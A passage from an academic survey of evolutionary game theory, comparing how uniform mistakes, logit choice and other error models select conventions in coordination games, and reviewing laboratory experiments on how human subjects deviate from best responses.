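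Under uniform mistakes, equilibrium 1 prevails in a large population if x* is below one half, and equilibrium 2 prevails if x* is above one half. As r rises, x* falls steadily from 1 to 0, so it passes one half exactly once.

Under logit choice, the outcome again depends on strategy 1's advantage averaged over all population states, now computed from these values. For extremely cautious people the average is −2, because they compare the two worst payoffs, 0 and 2. For extreme gamblers it is +1, because they compare the two best, 4 and 3. It rises steadily in between and crosses zero once. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the same holds in every symmetric two-strategy coordination game where the payoff-dominant and maximin equilibria differ. Each rule has a single cutoff, with the maximin equilibrium prevailing below it and the payoff-dominant one above it.

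They note that the cutoff may depend on the rule, and in this game it does. Write y for exp(r). Under uniform mistakes, x* equals one half when y⁴ − y² = y³ − 1. Both sides contain the factor y − 1, and dividing it out leaves

y³ = y + 1, so y = 1.325 and r = 0.281

Under logit choice, integrating the two values over all states gives 4y⁴/(y⁴ − 1) − 1/r for strategy 1 and (3y − 2)/(y − 1) − 1/r for strategy 2. They are equal when

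y³ = y + 2, so y = 1.521 and r = 0.420

Between 0.281 and 0.420 the rules disagree. The table gives escape costs per member of the population, with the harder equilibrium to leave in bold:

| r | Uniform: leaving 1 | Uniform: leaving 2 | Logit: leaving 1 | Logit: leaving 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.23 | **0.77** | 0.20 | **1.28** |
| 0 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.40 | **0.90** |
| 0.35 | **0.52** | 0.48 | 0.55 | **0.63** |
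| 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.40 | **0.64** | 0.46 |

At r = 0.35, leaving equilibrium 2 takes slightly fewer people than leaving equilibrium 1, so equilibrium 2 is easier to leave under uniform mistakes. But people who leave equilibrium 2 lose 1.32 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who leave equilibrium 1, because the first person to leave equilibrium 2 gives up 3. This makes equilibrium 2 harder to leave under logit choice. If the loss fell linearly as more people left, the equilibrium that took more people to leave would always have the larger total loss too, and the two rules would agree.

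The bend comes from converting utilities back into payoff units. Ranking actions by the average of exp(r × payoff) gives the same choices as ranking them by the entropic measure, and that average is linear in the population shares. If logit revisers measured their losses on that scale, their cutoff would also be 0.281. The disagreement therefore comes from the assumption that a risk-loving person's error rate depends on the sure payoff she forgoes rather than the utility.

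People at both cutoffs are clearly risk-seeking. At r = 0.281, a person values an even chance of 4 or 0, which averages 2, at 2.535. That is more than the 2.5 average of an even chance of 2 or 3. The cutoffs also depend on how well off people are in each convention. In the variant with rows (7, 0) and (5, 3), lone deviators lose as much as in the original game, but the uniform cutoff falls to about 0.09.

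Uniform mistakes depend only on which action ranks higher, so results under that rule extend to any utility function. Nax and Newton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run*, show that a risk-dominant equilibrium remains risk-dominant under every form of risk aversion exactly when it is also maximin, and under every form of risk seeking exactly when it is also payoff-dominant. Equilibrium 2 is maximin but not payoff-dominant, so it does not remain risk-dominant under some forms of risk seeking.

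Loss aversion has much the same effect as risk aversion. If the payoff from a shared stag in the first stag hunt rises from 3 to 5, the rows become (5, 0) and (2, 2), and All-Stag is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant but still not maximin. Suppose hunters regard 2 as normal and feel any shortfall below it k times as strongly as an equal gain. When half the others hunt stag, hunting stag gives an even chance of +3 or −2k and hunting hare gives 0, so All-Hare has the wider basin once k exceeds 1.5. Sawa and Wu (2018), in *Prospect dynamics and loss dominance*, found that risk dominance is no longer enough when people are loss-averse, and proposed a stricter test, that an equilibrium be both risk-dominant and maximin. Nax and Newton trace the result to risk aversion in general, since ordinary risk aversion with no reference point requires the same test.

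Some games have no such conflict. In *Reference-dependent preferences, super-dominance and stochastic stability*, Sawa and Wu (2018) call an equilibrium super-dominant if it is both payoff-dominant and maximin. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a super-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable for every r, under both rules, with one population or two. In their example, which has payoff rows (4, 1) and (0, 2), equilibrium 1 is super-dominant.

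The one-population case has a short proof. When a share x of the population plays strategy 1, that strategy earns 4 with probability x and 1 otherwise. When a share x plays strategy 2 instead, strategy 2 earns 2 with probability x and 0 otherwise. Anyone who prefers more to less values the first prospect more highly, whatever her attitude to risk. Strategy 1 is therefore better when the population splits evenly, so it is selected under uniform mistakes. Its advantage averaged over all states is also positive, so it is selected under logit choice too.

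### People who err more after a bad result

In biology, organisms in poor condition can have higher mutation rates. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019), in *The evolution of conventions under condition-dependent mistakes*, apply this idea to conventions by assuming that people who earned more in the previous round are less likely to make a mistake. They give two reasons. Well-fed and healthy people may make fewer mistakes, and if mistakes are really experiments, people who are doing well have less reason to experiment.

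People play in pairs, so what a person earned depends on whom she met. After each round, a pair separates with probability t, and those without a partner pair up at random. At t = 1 everyone meets a random person each round, and as t approaches 0 partnerships become nearly permanent. A reviser chooses before she knows whether her partner will stay. She expects him to repeat his last action if he stays, and otherwise expects to meet a random member of the population.

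A convention is easier to overturn when partners tend to stay together. Suppose everyone plays strategy 1 in the worked game, and one man switches to strategy 2 by mistake. If his partner also switches, she gains 3 if they stay together and loses 2 if they separate, because she then meets a strategy-1 player. In a large population, she switches if 3 × (1 − t) is at least 2 × t, where t is the probability that they separate. This means t is at most 0.6. The two may then separate and convert new partners in the same way, so a single mistake can move the whole population to strategy 2. In equilibrium 2, the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, so one mistake is enough if t is at most 0.4. Above these values, the number of mistakes needed grows with the population.

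Bilancini and Boncinelli compare this error model with uniform mistakes and with mistakes that become rarer as the expected loss grows, a class that includes logit choice. Here is what prevails in a large population in the worked game and in the stag hunt with the more valuable stag:

| Mistakes are | Payoffs (4, 0) and (2, 3) | Payoffs (5, 0) and (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Tie up to t = 0.4, then equilibrium 2 | Tie up to t = 0.4, then Stag |
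| Rarer when the loss is larger | Equilibrium 2 at every t | Stag at every t |
| Rarer when the last payoff was larger | Equilibrium 1 up to t = 0.4, then equilibrium 2 | Stag, unless t is high and errors respond strongly to payoffs |

In the first column, when t is at most 0.4, one mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so the one where that mistake is rarer is harder to leave. The person who makes the mistake loses 2 in equilibrium 1 and 3 in equilibrium 2, so equilibrium 2 is harder to leave under loss-based errors. But people earn 4 in equilibrium 1 and 3 in equilibrium 2. If people make fewer mistakes when they earn more, equilibrium 1, the efficient one, is harder to leave.

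All-Hare prevails in the last entry of the second column, even though Stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Here the step cost of a mistake is 1 plus the person's last payoff, and everyone meets a random partner each round. Leaving all-Stag takes mistakes by 60 per cent of the population. After the first mistake, each further one can come from a stag hunter who has just met a hare hunter and earned nothing, so it costs only 1. The total is 0.6 per member. Leaving all-Hare takes mistakes by only 40 per cent, but a hare hunter earns 2 whomever she meets, so each mistake costs 3. The total is 1.2 per member, twice that for leaving all-Stag.

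Bilancini and Boncinelli describe this as a contagion of mistakes, in which a deviator lowers the payoff of the person she meets, who is then more likely to deviate too. The maximin strategy protects people from this. Longer partnerships weaken the protection, because they reduce the number of mistakes needed to leave all-Hare by a larger proportion than the number needed to leave all-Stag. With these step costs, all-Hare prevails only if t is above 0.7.

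Small changes in how people meet, or in what they know when they choose, can change which equilibrium prevails. If everyone plays against everyone else in each round, nobody has an unlucky meeting, so mistakes are rarer where people earn more, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium can prevail without being risk-dominant. If people learn whether their partner is staying before they choose, one mistake is always enough, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium prevails at every t. On Ellison's ring it may prevail when the ring is small, but beyond some size the risk-dominant convention prevails again.

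### With free error rates, any equilibrium can prevail

Bergin and Lipman (1996) had already studied how far such reversals can go in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. Their example has payoffs (8, 0) and (4, 6), exactly twice those of the worked game, and they let the error rate differ between the two basins. Their reason is again contentment, since everyone in equilibrium 1 already earns the highest payoff in the game. The error rate is e in the basin of equilibrium 2 and e raised to the power α in the basin of equilibrium 1. In a large population, the cost per member is then 0.4 × α for leaving equilibrium 1 and 0.6 for leaving equilibrium 2, so equilibrium 1 prevails once α exceeds 1.5. Weidenholzer's mixed population, with its squared error rate, was the case α = 2.

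In a population of 20 where leaving equilibrium 1 takes eight mistakes and leaving equilibrium 2 takes twelve, the two equilibria are about equally likely if people err once in 1,000 revisions near equilibrium 1 and once in 100 near equilibrium 2, because 0.001⁸ equals 0.01¹². If the error rate near equilibrium 2 falls to one in 10,000, the rate near equilibrium 1 has to fall to one in a million to keep them about equally likely. A fixed ratio between the error rates does not change which equilibrium is selected, so changing the selection requires one rate to vanish faster than the other.

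Their general theorem applies to any adjustment process without errors and any description of how errors move the population between states. If the error rate may differ from state to state, every long-run outcome of the error-free process is the limit of the long-run outcomes of some process with errors, as those errors vanish. Any convention can therefore prevail, and so can any mixture, such as 70 per cent of the time in one convention and 30 per cent in another.

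The argument for two conventions starts by dividing a small total amount of error between them. If convention 1 gets none of it, the population eventually reaches convention 1 and never leaves, so its long-run share of time there is 1. If convention 2 gets none, the population ends up in convention 2 for good, and the share is 0. As the division shifts from one extreme to the other, the share moves continuously from 1 to 0, taking every value in between. The same holds for any smaller total, so any given share can be kept as the total goes to zero, which gives the result. For more conventions, Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem to show that some division produces any given set of time shares.

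The theorem shows that suitable error rates exist, but not that anyone makes mistakes at those rates. Uniform mistakes and logit choice each give a definite prediction because they restrict how error rates vary between states. Bergin and Lipman list arguments for several restrictions. Mistakes might be pure noise, which suggests equal rates everywhere, or mistakes that lose more payoff might vanish faster than those that lose less. They saw no way to choose between these without a model of why people err. One could read their result as showing that adding noise is a futile way to choose between equilibria, but they also offer a more constructive reading, that economists need a theory of mistakes.

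### Explaining mistakes

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (published in 2002 as *Evolution in games with endogenous mistake probabilities*), supply one such theory. People have trembling hands and can steady them with effort. A person who would lose d by a mistake chooses her error probability e to make the following as small as possible:

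e × d + w × v(e)

Here v(e) is the effort needed to keep errors down to e, and w is the weight of effort relative to payoffs. Effort rises more and more steeply as e falls, and no finite effort eliminates mistakes. For example, if v(e) = e − ln e, the best choice is e = w/(w + d).

With w = 0.01, such a person errs once in 201 revisions when a mistake loses 2, and once in 301 when it loses 3. With w = 0.0001, the figures are one in 20,001 and one in 30,001. Larger losses make mistakes rarer, but the ratio of the two error rates stays close to 3 to 2, so all mistakes vanish at the same rate. As w approaches 0, only the number of mistakes matters, as under uniform mistakes. Van Damme and Weibull prove this for a broad class of effort functions and conclude that Young's results still hold when people choose how careful to be.

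Whether careful people end up closer to uniform mistakes or to logit choice can depend on whether perfect control is impossible or just takes a finite effort. Suppose v(e) = e × ln e − e + 1 instead, so that removing all mistakes takes an effort of 1. The best choice is then e = exp(−d/w), and the step costs are those of logit choice with beta = 1/w.

In a symmetric two-strategy game played by one population, the distinction does not affect which equilibrium is selected. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin, and van Damme and Weibull describe that basin as also deeper, because people are more careful there.

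With two roles, their results require the two sides to have similar effort functions. Suppose the row player earns 2 and the column player 1 in one equilibrium, the reverse in the other, and both earn nothing if they fail to coordinate. If only column players err, two thirds of the column choices that row players observe must be mistakes to end the row players' favourite equilibrium, but one third is enough to end the other, so the side that never errs gets the equilibrium it prefers. Even when both sides have the same effort function, an oddly shaped one can make mistakes that lose 1 vastly more common than mistakes that lose 2 at some levels of w, and the selected equilibrium may then never settle as w falls.

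*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result comes from the assumption that players consider payoff losses when deciding how careful to be, not from control costs. The comparison with Bilancini and Boncinelli supports this. Bergin and Lipman had suggested two reasons why error rates might vary: people may avoid mistakes that would lose them a lot, and they may experiment less when they earn a lot. Van Damme and Weibull model the first and get risk dominance, while Bilancini and Boncinelli model the second and find that risk dominance can fail.

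Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, questions whether noise should vanish. Near the tipping point between two conventions, a mistake barely lowers a person's payoff, so people have little reason to take care. Ille argues that if the two basins are about equally large, the population may stay near a mixture and never settle on a convention. In van Damme and Weibull's model, the range of states where people have little reason to take care shrinks as w falls, so the objection is strongest when care takes more effort.

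### Results for whole classes of rules

The other reply to Bergin and Lipman is to ask what many error rules have in common instead of choosing one. Blume's condition did this for rules based on payoff differences. Newton's *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules* (2019) is a later version of *Building Stable Conventions* and was published in 2021 as *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules*. It starts from a condition that Marcin Pęski introduced in 2010. Pęski calls a process asymmetric towards strategy A if leaving A is always at least as hard as leaving B in a comparable position. More exactly, if everyone who plays B in one state plays A in another, a switch from A to B in the first state must cost at least as much as a switch from B to A in the second. Pęski proved that if the whole process has this property, the convention in which everyone plays A is stochastically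 stable.

Newton shows that one can check the property person by person. If Alice alternates between two rules, the cost of her switch is the smaller of the two rules' costs. When each rule's cost of leaving A is at least as large as its cost of leaving B, the same is true of the smaller costs. The same reasoning applies when Alice and Bob follow different rules. The property also holds when people revise at the same time, provided that they choose independently.

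In the worked game, suppose a share m of the others plays the same strategy as the reviser. The reviser then loses 5m − 2 by leaving strategy 2 and 5m − 3 by leaving strategy 1. The first loss is always larger by 1, so a rule based on the reviser's own loss is asymmetric towards strategy 2 if a larger loss never makes a mistake more likely. This is why mixing such rules did not change the selection.

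Rules based on the level of one's own payoff need stronger conditions. Newton finds that they pass if the strategy gives at least as high a payoff as the other, both when two people choose the same strategy and when they choose different ones. These conditions define super-dominance, and they also suffice for people who copy whoever has the highest payoff. Neither strategy meets them in the worked game, because strategy 1 has the higher payoff when choices match and strategy 2 has the higher payoff when they differ. This is why the matching arrangements could decide the outcome in Bilancini and Boncinelli's analysis.

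The mirror-state comparison for super-dominant equilibria also fits this framework. In the game with rows (4, 1) and (0, 2), the rules of risk-lovers and risk-avoiders are both asymmetric towards strategy 1, so equilibrium 1 remains stochastically stable in a population with any mix of the two.

The theorems apply only when everyone's rule leans towards the same strategy. Suppose half the people in the worked game care only about average payoffs and the other half are gamblers with r = 0.6, all with uniform mistakes. The gamblers start to prefer strategy 1 once 39.6 per cent of the population plays it, and the others start to prefer strategy 2 once 40 per cent play it. In either case, when one group switches, the other follows, so equilibrium 1 is slightly harder to leave. If the gamblers have r = 0.5 instead, they don't switch to strategy 1 until 42.7 per cent play it, so equilibrium 2 prevails,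 although a population of only these gamblers would settle on equilibrium 1.

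## What people do in the laboratory

Uniform mistakes and logit choice are assumptions about how people err, and experimenters can test them by watching people play. In *What noise matters?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Nax (2021) describe moving from Blume's question of how noise matters to the question of which kinds of noise people produce.

The experiments all use much the same method. Twenty or so students sit at separate computers and play a coordination game for 150 or 200 rounds. After each round they learn something about what the others chose. For every choice, the experimenters work out the best response to the previous round and count anything else as a deviation. The count therefore depends on the assumption that players respond to the previous round, so someone who expects the others to change and acts on it is counted as making a mistake.

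Three experiments come closest to the models. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) examines individual deviations on networks, and *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) examines whole groups in the same sessions. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016), two groups with opposite preferences play together. Hwang and colleagues ran a version of the contract game in which their theory predicts the egalitarian bargain.

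| | Mäs and Nax | Lim and Neary | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Two colours, four neighbours each | Two actions, everyone plays everyone | Five contracts, two sides |
| People per session | 20 | 20 | 10 on each side |
| Sessions | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Rounds | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Feedback | Neighbours' last colours | Total on each action, own payoff | Other side's last choices, own payoff |
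| Knew others' payoffs? | No | Yes | No |
| Best responses | 96% | 92% | 93% |

### Costly mistakes are rarer

In the network experiment, each of 260 students in Zurich chose red or blue. A person earned 1 point for every neighbour with the same colour. Half of each group also earned a bonus for choosing blue, and the other half for choosing red. The bonus was 1 point in some sessions and 3 in others. With four neighbours and an odd bonus, nobody can be indifferent, and a person who makes a mistake loses 1, 3, 5 or 7 points.

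Mäs and Nax found that deviations were less frequent when they lost more. Mäs and Helbing estimated the logit precision from all the choices at beta = 1.5 per point, with a standard error of 0.02. These are the error rates that follow, next to a uniform rate that matches the overall 4 per cent:

| Points lost by a mistake | Logit choice, beta = 1.5 | Uniform mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% |
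| 3 | 1.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 4% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 4% |

Mäs and Nax found differences between individuals, so the estimated beta of 1.5 describes a mixture of careful and careless people, despite its small standard error. They also found that deviation rates varied with the payoffs people had recently received, in a way that resembles trial and error. Neither logit choice nor uniform mistakes allows for this dependence on recent payoffs.

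Mäs and Helbing then asked whether the estimate predicts what a whole group does. They arranged six groups in rings, where each person's neighbours were the two nearest people on each side, and people with a red bonus alternated with people with a blue one. In the first round 78 per cent chose the colour of their bonus. If everyone did so and nobody erred, the ring would stay split. When the bonus is 1, a person who errs in the split ring loses only 1 point, and two suitably placed mistakes can start a cascade that turns the ring one colour. All three groups with this bonus soon agreed on a colour. When the bonus is 3, people abandon their own colour only if all four neighbours show the other one, so scattered mistakes die out. All three groups with this bonus stayed split for 150 rounds. Simulations with beta = 1.5 had predicted both outcomes.

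This is good evidence that rare mistakes can decide what a group ends up doing, but it is little evidence of which kind of mistake people make. At a uniform rate of 4 per cent, 20 people would make about eight mistakes in ten rounds. That is easily enough to set off a cascade in the first case, and in the second case those mistakes would die out too. The argument for logit choice depends on the individual error rates.

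Lim and Neary chose their game because different rules for mistakes often lead to the same outcome. They cite a classic experiment, published in 1990 by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which larger groups reliably ended at the inefficient, risk-dominant equilibrium. All the standard models of mistakes predict that outcome, so the result supports each of them equally.

In one experiment, 20 students in Hong Kong belong to group A or group B, and each chooses one action, a or b, to play against all 19 others. Two players who choose different actions earn nothing from their match. In Game 1, an A player earns 0.57 when both play a and 0.43 when both play b, while a B player earns 0.33 and 0.67 respectively. A player's payoff is the average over the 19 matches. Group A has 11 players in Game 1, 12 in Game 2 and 15 in Game 3, and group B's preference for b is stronger in Games 2 and 3 than in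 Game 1.

Here is how often people deviated, with the loss of a lone deviator when everybody plays the action in question:

| Who, and their best response | Game 1: loss, rate | Game 2: loss, rate | Game 3: loss, rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A players, a | 0.57, 2.25% | 0.58, 1.38% | 0.58, 6.54% |
| B players, a | 0.33, 20.85% | 0.29, 18.39% | 0.20, 34.75% |
| A players, b | 0.43, 15.76% | 0.42, 78.57% | 0.42, 12.63% |
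| B players, b | 0.67, 9.39% | 0.71, 4.77% | 0.80, 1.47% |

Uniform mistakes can't produce the rates in this table. In Game 1, with a as the best response, B players deviated nine times as often as A players, and such differences would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). Players mostly deviated less often when deviating lost them more, and in Game 3 this held without exception. The odd figure of 78.57 per cent probably comes from very few choices, since the Game 2 groups ended up on a.

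Lim and Neary nevertheless reject logit choice. They ran a probit regression on 47,280 choices to estimate how the probability of a deviation depends on the payoff from the best response, the payoff from the deviation, the round, the person's group, and whether she had deviated in the previous round. Under logit choice, only the difference between the two payoffs matters, so their coefficients should be equal in size, negative for the best-response payoff and positive for the deviation payoff. Over all games, the coefficient on the best-response payoff was −0.055 and highly significant, while the coefficient on the deviation payoff was −0.005, which is close to zero and has the wrong sign. The two coefficients did not both have the predicted signs in any session. Lim and Neary conclude that deviations depend on what the best response earns but not on what the deviation earns.

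That conclusion is weaker than it looks because most of the first effect comes from Game 3. The best-response coefficient is negative and significant at the 5 per cent level in three of that game's four sessions, but in only one of the eight sessions of the other games.

The other reason lies in the game. If m of the 19 others play a, an A player earns 0.57 × m/19 from a and 0.43 × (19 − m)/19 from b. Either payoff determines the other. When a is her best response, the loss from a mistake is

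loss = (payoff from the best response)/0.57 − 0.43

Among A players who should play a, a mistake rate that depends on the best-response payoff also depends on the loss, and only the units differ. A regression can separate the two payoffs only by comparing A players with B players, or people on opposite sides of the tipping point, and those people also differ in other ways. The data are strong evidence against uniform mistakes. The main evidence against logit choice is the time trend and the repeated deviations described below.

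The bargaining experiment has the same limitation. Hwang and colleagues found that people deviated more when their best response paid less, on both sides of the market and for demands both above and below the best response. A logistic regression on payoff differences, which allows for error rates that fall over time, also supports payoff dependence. But at a convention in the contract game, a deviator loses her whole payoff, which is also what she earned last round. People who err less when they are content would therefore produce the same pattern as people who err less when they have more to lose.

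An experiment in which people form links with one another also supports loss-sensitive errors. Carrillo's discussion paper reports that most choices were myopically rational, and that deviations were more common when people lost less by them and when people could undo them later. In the repeated games described here, every error lasts only one round, so people can experiment with little to lose.

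A person's precision, beta, may not be a fixed trait. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) had people play coordination games whose payoffs came from a narrower or a wider range. People coordinated more often when the range was narrow, as expected if they spread limited attention over the games they are likely to face. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise. If they are right, a beta estimated in one set of games may not carry over to another, even for the same person and the same stakes.

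### Who deviates, and towards what

Lim and Neary also tested whether deviations are intentional, which they call "directed". The deviation rates in their table are consistent with this. When a was the best response, B players deviated far more than A players, and when b was the best response, A players deviated more than B players.

With only two actions, though, directed mistakes and logit choice are hard to tell apart. The group that dislikes a convention earns less from it and so loses less by leaving it. Logit choice therefore predicts that its members deviate more often, even if they don't do so on purpose.

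The size of the payoff loss partly explains how often players deviated. In Game 1, A players deviated from a in 2.25 per cent of their choices at a loss of 0.57, which corresponds to a beta of about 6.6. With the same beta, B players, who lose 0.33, should deviate 10 per cent of the time, but they deviated 21 per cent of the time. The same calculation predicts 11 per cent for B players in Game 2, where the observed rate was 18 per cent, and 29 per cent in Game 3, where it was 35 per cent. B players therefore deviated more than their losses explain in all three games. The calculation is rough, because it treats every choice as if the rest of the group were already fully coordinated.

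A strict version of the directed model also fails. Under it, an A player never leaves a when a is her best response, but A players did so in every game. It also implies that groups would spend much of their time split, with A players on a and B players on b, which Lim and Neary never observed.

The main advantage of the design by Hwang and colleagues is that it offers more actions, which gives a cleaner test. At a convention in the contract game, every deviation loses the same amount, so uniform mistakes and logit choice both predict that deviators pick among the wrong contracts at random. If deviators instead favor the contracts that would pay them more if their partners agreed to them, neither model explains the pattern.

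Of 1,012 deviations, 844 (83 per cent) were demands for a better contract. If deviators had picked contracts at random, the share would have been about 62 per cent, because the poorer side deviates more and has more contracts that would improve its position. The breakdown by best response shows where the excess comes from. Side 1 does better under the Nash contract than under the other two, and side 2 does worse.

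| Best response | Side | Rate of deviation | Deviations asking for more | If picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian contract | 1 | 11% | 94% | 75% |
| | 2 | 3% | 55% | 25% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky contract | 1 | 11% | 94% | 50% |
| | 2 | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| Nash contract | 1 | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| | 2 | 11% | 97% | 75% |

Four of the six differences are significant at the 0.1% level. The exceptions are side 2 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky contract and side 1 at the Nash contract, where people rarely deviated. People who deviate often nearly always ask for more. Some deviations go the other way, so intention is a strong tendency, whereas the bargaining models treat it as an absolute restriction.

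The row for the egalitarian contract fits the theory poorly. Under logit choice with intentional mistakes, this contract lasts because neither side can deviate from it without a substantial loss of payoff. Yet side 1 deviated 11 per cent of the time and side 2 only 3 per cent. Side 1 had three better contracts to try and side 2 had one, which may account for much of the gap at noise levels like these. The row also comes almost entirely from a single session, so a couple of subjects who deviated often could have produced it.

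### Learning, stubbornness and signals

Under both rules, a person's chance of erring depends only on the current state. Lim and Neary found that people's chance of erring changes with practice and depends on whether they erred last time.

In Lim and Neary's experiment, deviations became rarer as the sessions went on. The rank correlation between the round number and the share of deviations was −0.71. In the regression, each round lowers the probit index by about 0.003, or 0.6 over 200 rounds. Other things equal, someone who errs 10 per cent of the time at the start errs about 3 per cent of the time at the end. Lim and Neary interpret this as people learning to control their behaviour. A session therefore has no single error rate, and an estimate averaged over all rounds overstates the rate at the end.

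Deviations also came in runs. In Game 1, someone who had just deviated did so again 53 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for someone who had just played a best response. In the other two games, the figures were 46 against 3 per cent and 56 against 4 per cent. Such runs make it easier for a population to leave a convention than the models imply, because early deviators can still be deviating when later ones join, so the necessary number need not all start deviating in the same round.

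Runs of deviations can arise in at least three ways. A person may start deviating and persist for a while. A few people may deviate much of the time while the rest almost never do, in which case the pooled data would show runs even if every individual followed a rule without memory. The time limit could also produce runs, because subjects had ten seconds to choose in most rounds, and if they missed the deadline the computer repeated their previous action.

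Some deviations were deliberate. In exit surveys, several of Lim and Neary's subjects said they had wanted to signal their unhappiness with the current state. Mäs and Helbing show similar cases, including one participant who kept choosing red, the colour of her bonus, although blue was the better choice round after round. Even so, Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations cluster in time or on the network. Their subjects did not know what anyone else earned, which perhaps gave them less reason to signal.

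Signalling costs participants little money in these experiments. In Zurich, the computer paid out three of the 150 rounds at 2 francs a point, so a point lost in one round lowered expected earnings by 4 centimes. Suppose a participant has a bonus of 1 and her group has settled on the wrong colour for her. She earns 4 points a round and would earn 5 if everyone switched. Choosing her preferred colour in protest loses her 3 points for that round. With 100 rounds to go, the protest raises her expected earnings if it has more than a 3 per cent chance of bringing the whole group over. She could not have calculated this exactly, since nobody told her how many rounds there were, but she could still have felt that a protest was worth trying.

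*Inexact Information, Strategic Sophistication and Equilibrium Transition* directly tests whether such behaviour changes what groups do. Groups played a coordination game repeatedly, with either more or less accurate information about what the other members were doing. Those with better information moved to more efficient equilibria more often, because more people kept deviating on purpose to lead the others there. This strategic teaching works only if others can see it. Evolutionary models predict the opposite, that transitions are more common when information is poor, for the same reason that small samples speed up the spread of an innovation.

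Best response can also fail to predict what people do. In seven further groups, Mäs and Helbing linked everyone only to people with the opposite bonus. If everyone starts with their own colour, best responses make them all switch back and forth, as on the ring when everyone revises at once. With a bonus of 1, logit errors at beta = 1.5 do not break this pattern within 150 rounds. In the experiment, people broke it almost immediately, and all three groups with that bonus settled on one colour. They evidently noticed that their neighbours were alternating. In this network the logit model predicted the wrong outcome for the group, although 96 per cent of choices across all the sessions were best responses.

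In *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Stephenson 2018), attackers and defenders chose between two targets in continuous time and gained something by matching the choices of their own side. Subjects frequently switched to a strategy that was earning less than their current one. The game has a single equilibrium, so there is no convention to leave. The result still bears on the size of the noise, because models in which people only switch to better strategies did not describe the subjects' behavior.

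### What two hundred rounds cannot show

Stochastic stability requires an unlimited horizon and vanishingly rare mistakes, and a session gives neither.

Lim and Neary's groups escaped from one basin to another between 5 and 27 times per session. Most of these moves were short. Their game has a third equilibrium, the split state in which A players choose a and B players choose b, and nearly every passage between all-a and all-b went through its basin. The following table compares the theoretical predictions, which Lim and Neary report for large numbers of rounds and rare mistakes, with where the groups ended up. The last two rows follow from the payoffs.

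| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes predict | all-b | all-a | all-a |
| Logit choice predicts | all-b | all-a | all-b |
| Intentional mistakes predict | all-b | all-b | all-b |
| Groups ended at | all-b | all-a | all-a |
| Deviators needed to go from split to all-a | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deviators needed to go from split to all-b | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The outcomes of all three games match the prediction of uniform mistakes, the rule that fits individual choices worst, but they may not be evidence for it. The groups in Game 1 started close to the split state, as one would expect when people begin with the action they like. If the groups in the other games did too, the last two rows explain the outcomes without any long-run theory. In Game 3, one B player who tries a is enough to bring the other B players along, whereas seven A players would have to deviate together to bring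 about all-b, and the groups went to all-a.

In the bargaining experiment, every group settled on a convention. Three chose the Nash contract, one the contract that is both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and the Logit solution, and one the egalitarian contract. Hwang and colleagues warn that this implies nothing about long-run norms, and a calculation shows why. At the Nash contract the poorer side deviated 11 per cent of the time. If its ten members hold out for a better contract, the other side gives way only when more than half of them, at least six, name the same one. If deviations are independent and all name the same contract, six or more occur together about once in 4,000 rounds, or once in twenty two-hour sessions. If the error rate falls to 3 per cent, this happens less than once in 7 million rounds. The time trend in Lim and Neary's data implies a decline of about that size within a single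 session.

Their argument for the egalitarian contract is therefore indirect. The observed deviations depend on payoffs and lean towards better contracts, and the model with those two properties selects the egalitarian contract. Three pilot sessions add little support, although the group reached that contract within a few rounds in all of them. Subjects in the pilots could see the other side's payoffs and probably applied a norm of fair division they already held, so the final design hid those payoffs.

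Experience and outside norms can also override the theory's mechanism. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium although it was risk-dominated. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by gradual adjustment, and the shape of the network didn't affect how likely they were to reach the payoff-dominant one. How subjects reacted when someone left an established equilibrium was also evidence against the idea that noise favours risk dominance. Uniform mistakes and logit choice both require people to follow a deviator once enough others have done so.

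Evolutionary models predict play better when the experimenter controls the forces acting on it. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, used control theory to steer groups towards a chosen equilibrium. The distribution of strategies, the cycles in play and the speed of convergence all agreed with the predictions. Because the controller selected the equilibrium, the result does not show which one rare mistakes would select without intervention.

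A remaining gap is that step costs describe vanishing noise, while these experiments measure error rates at one level of noise, which is not small. Suppose people err 18 per cent of the time when a mistake loses 1 point, as the Zurich estimate implies. Van Damme and Weibull's careful people, in the version where the error rate is w/(w + d), would then err 7 per cent of the time at a loss of 3 and 4 per cent at a loss of 5. Under logit choice, the rates would be 1.1 and 0.06 per cent. Yet as noise vanishes, the w/(w + d) rule selects the same equilibria as uniform mistakes do.

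The two rules differ most for the mistakes that lose the most points, where observations are fewest. If ten people who each stand to lose 5 points stay at a convention for 150 rounds, logit choice with beta = 1.5 predicts less than one deviation among their 1,500 choices, so one participant who keeps deviating is enough to spoil the estimate. A sharper test would be to multiply every payoff by the same factor and measure the ratio of the error rate for small losses to the error rate for large ones. This ratio grows exponentially with the factor under logit choice, but stays nearly constant under van Damme and Weibull's rule once mistakes are rare. None of the three main experiments varied the stakes this way.
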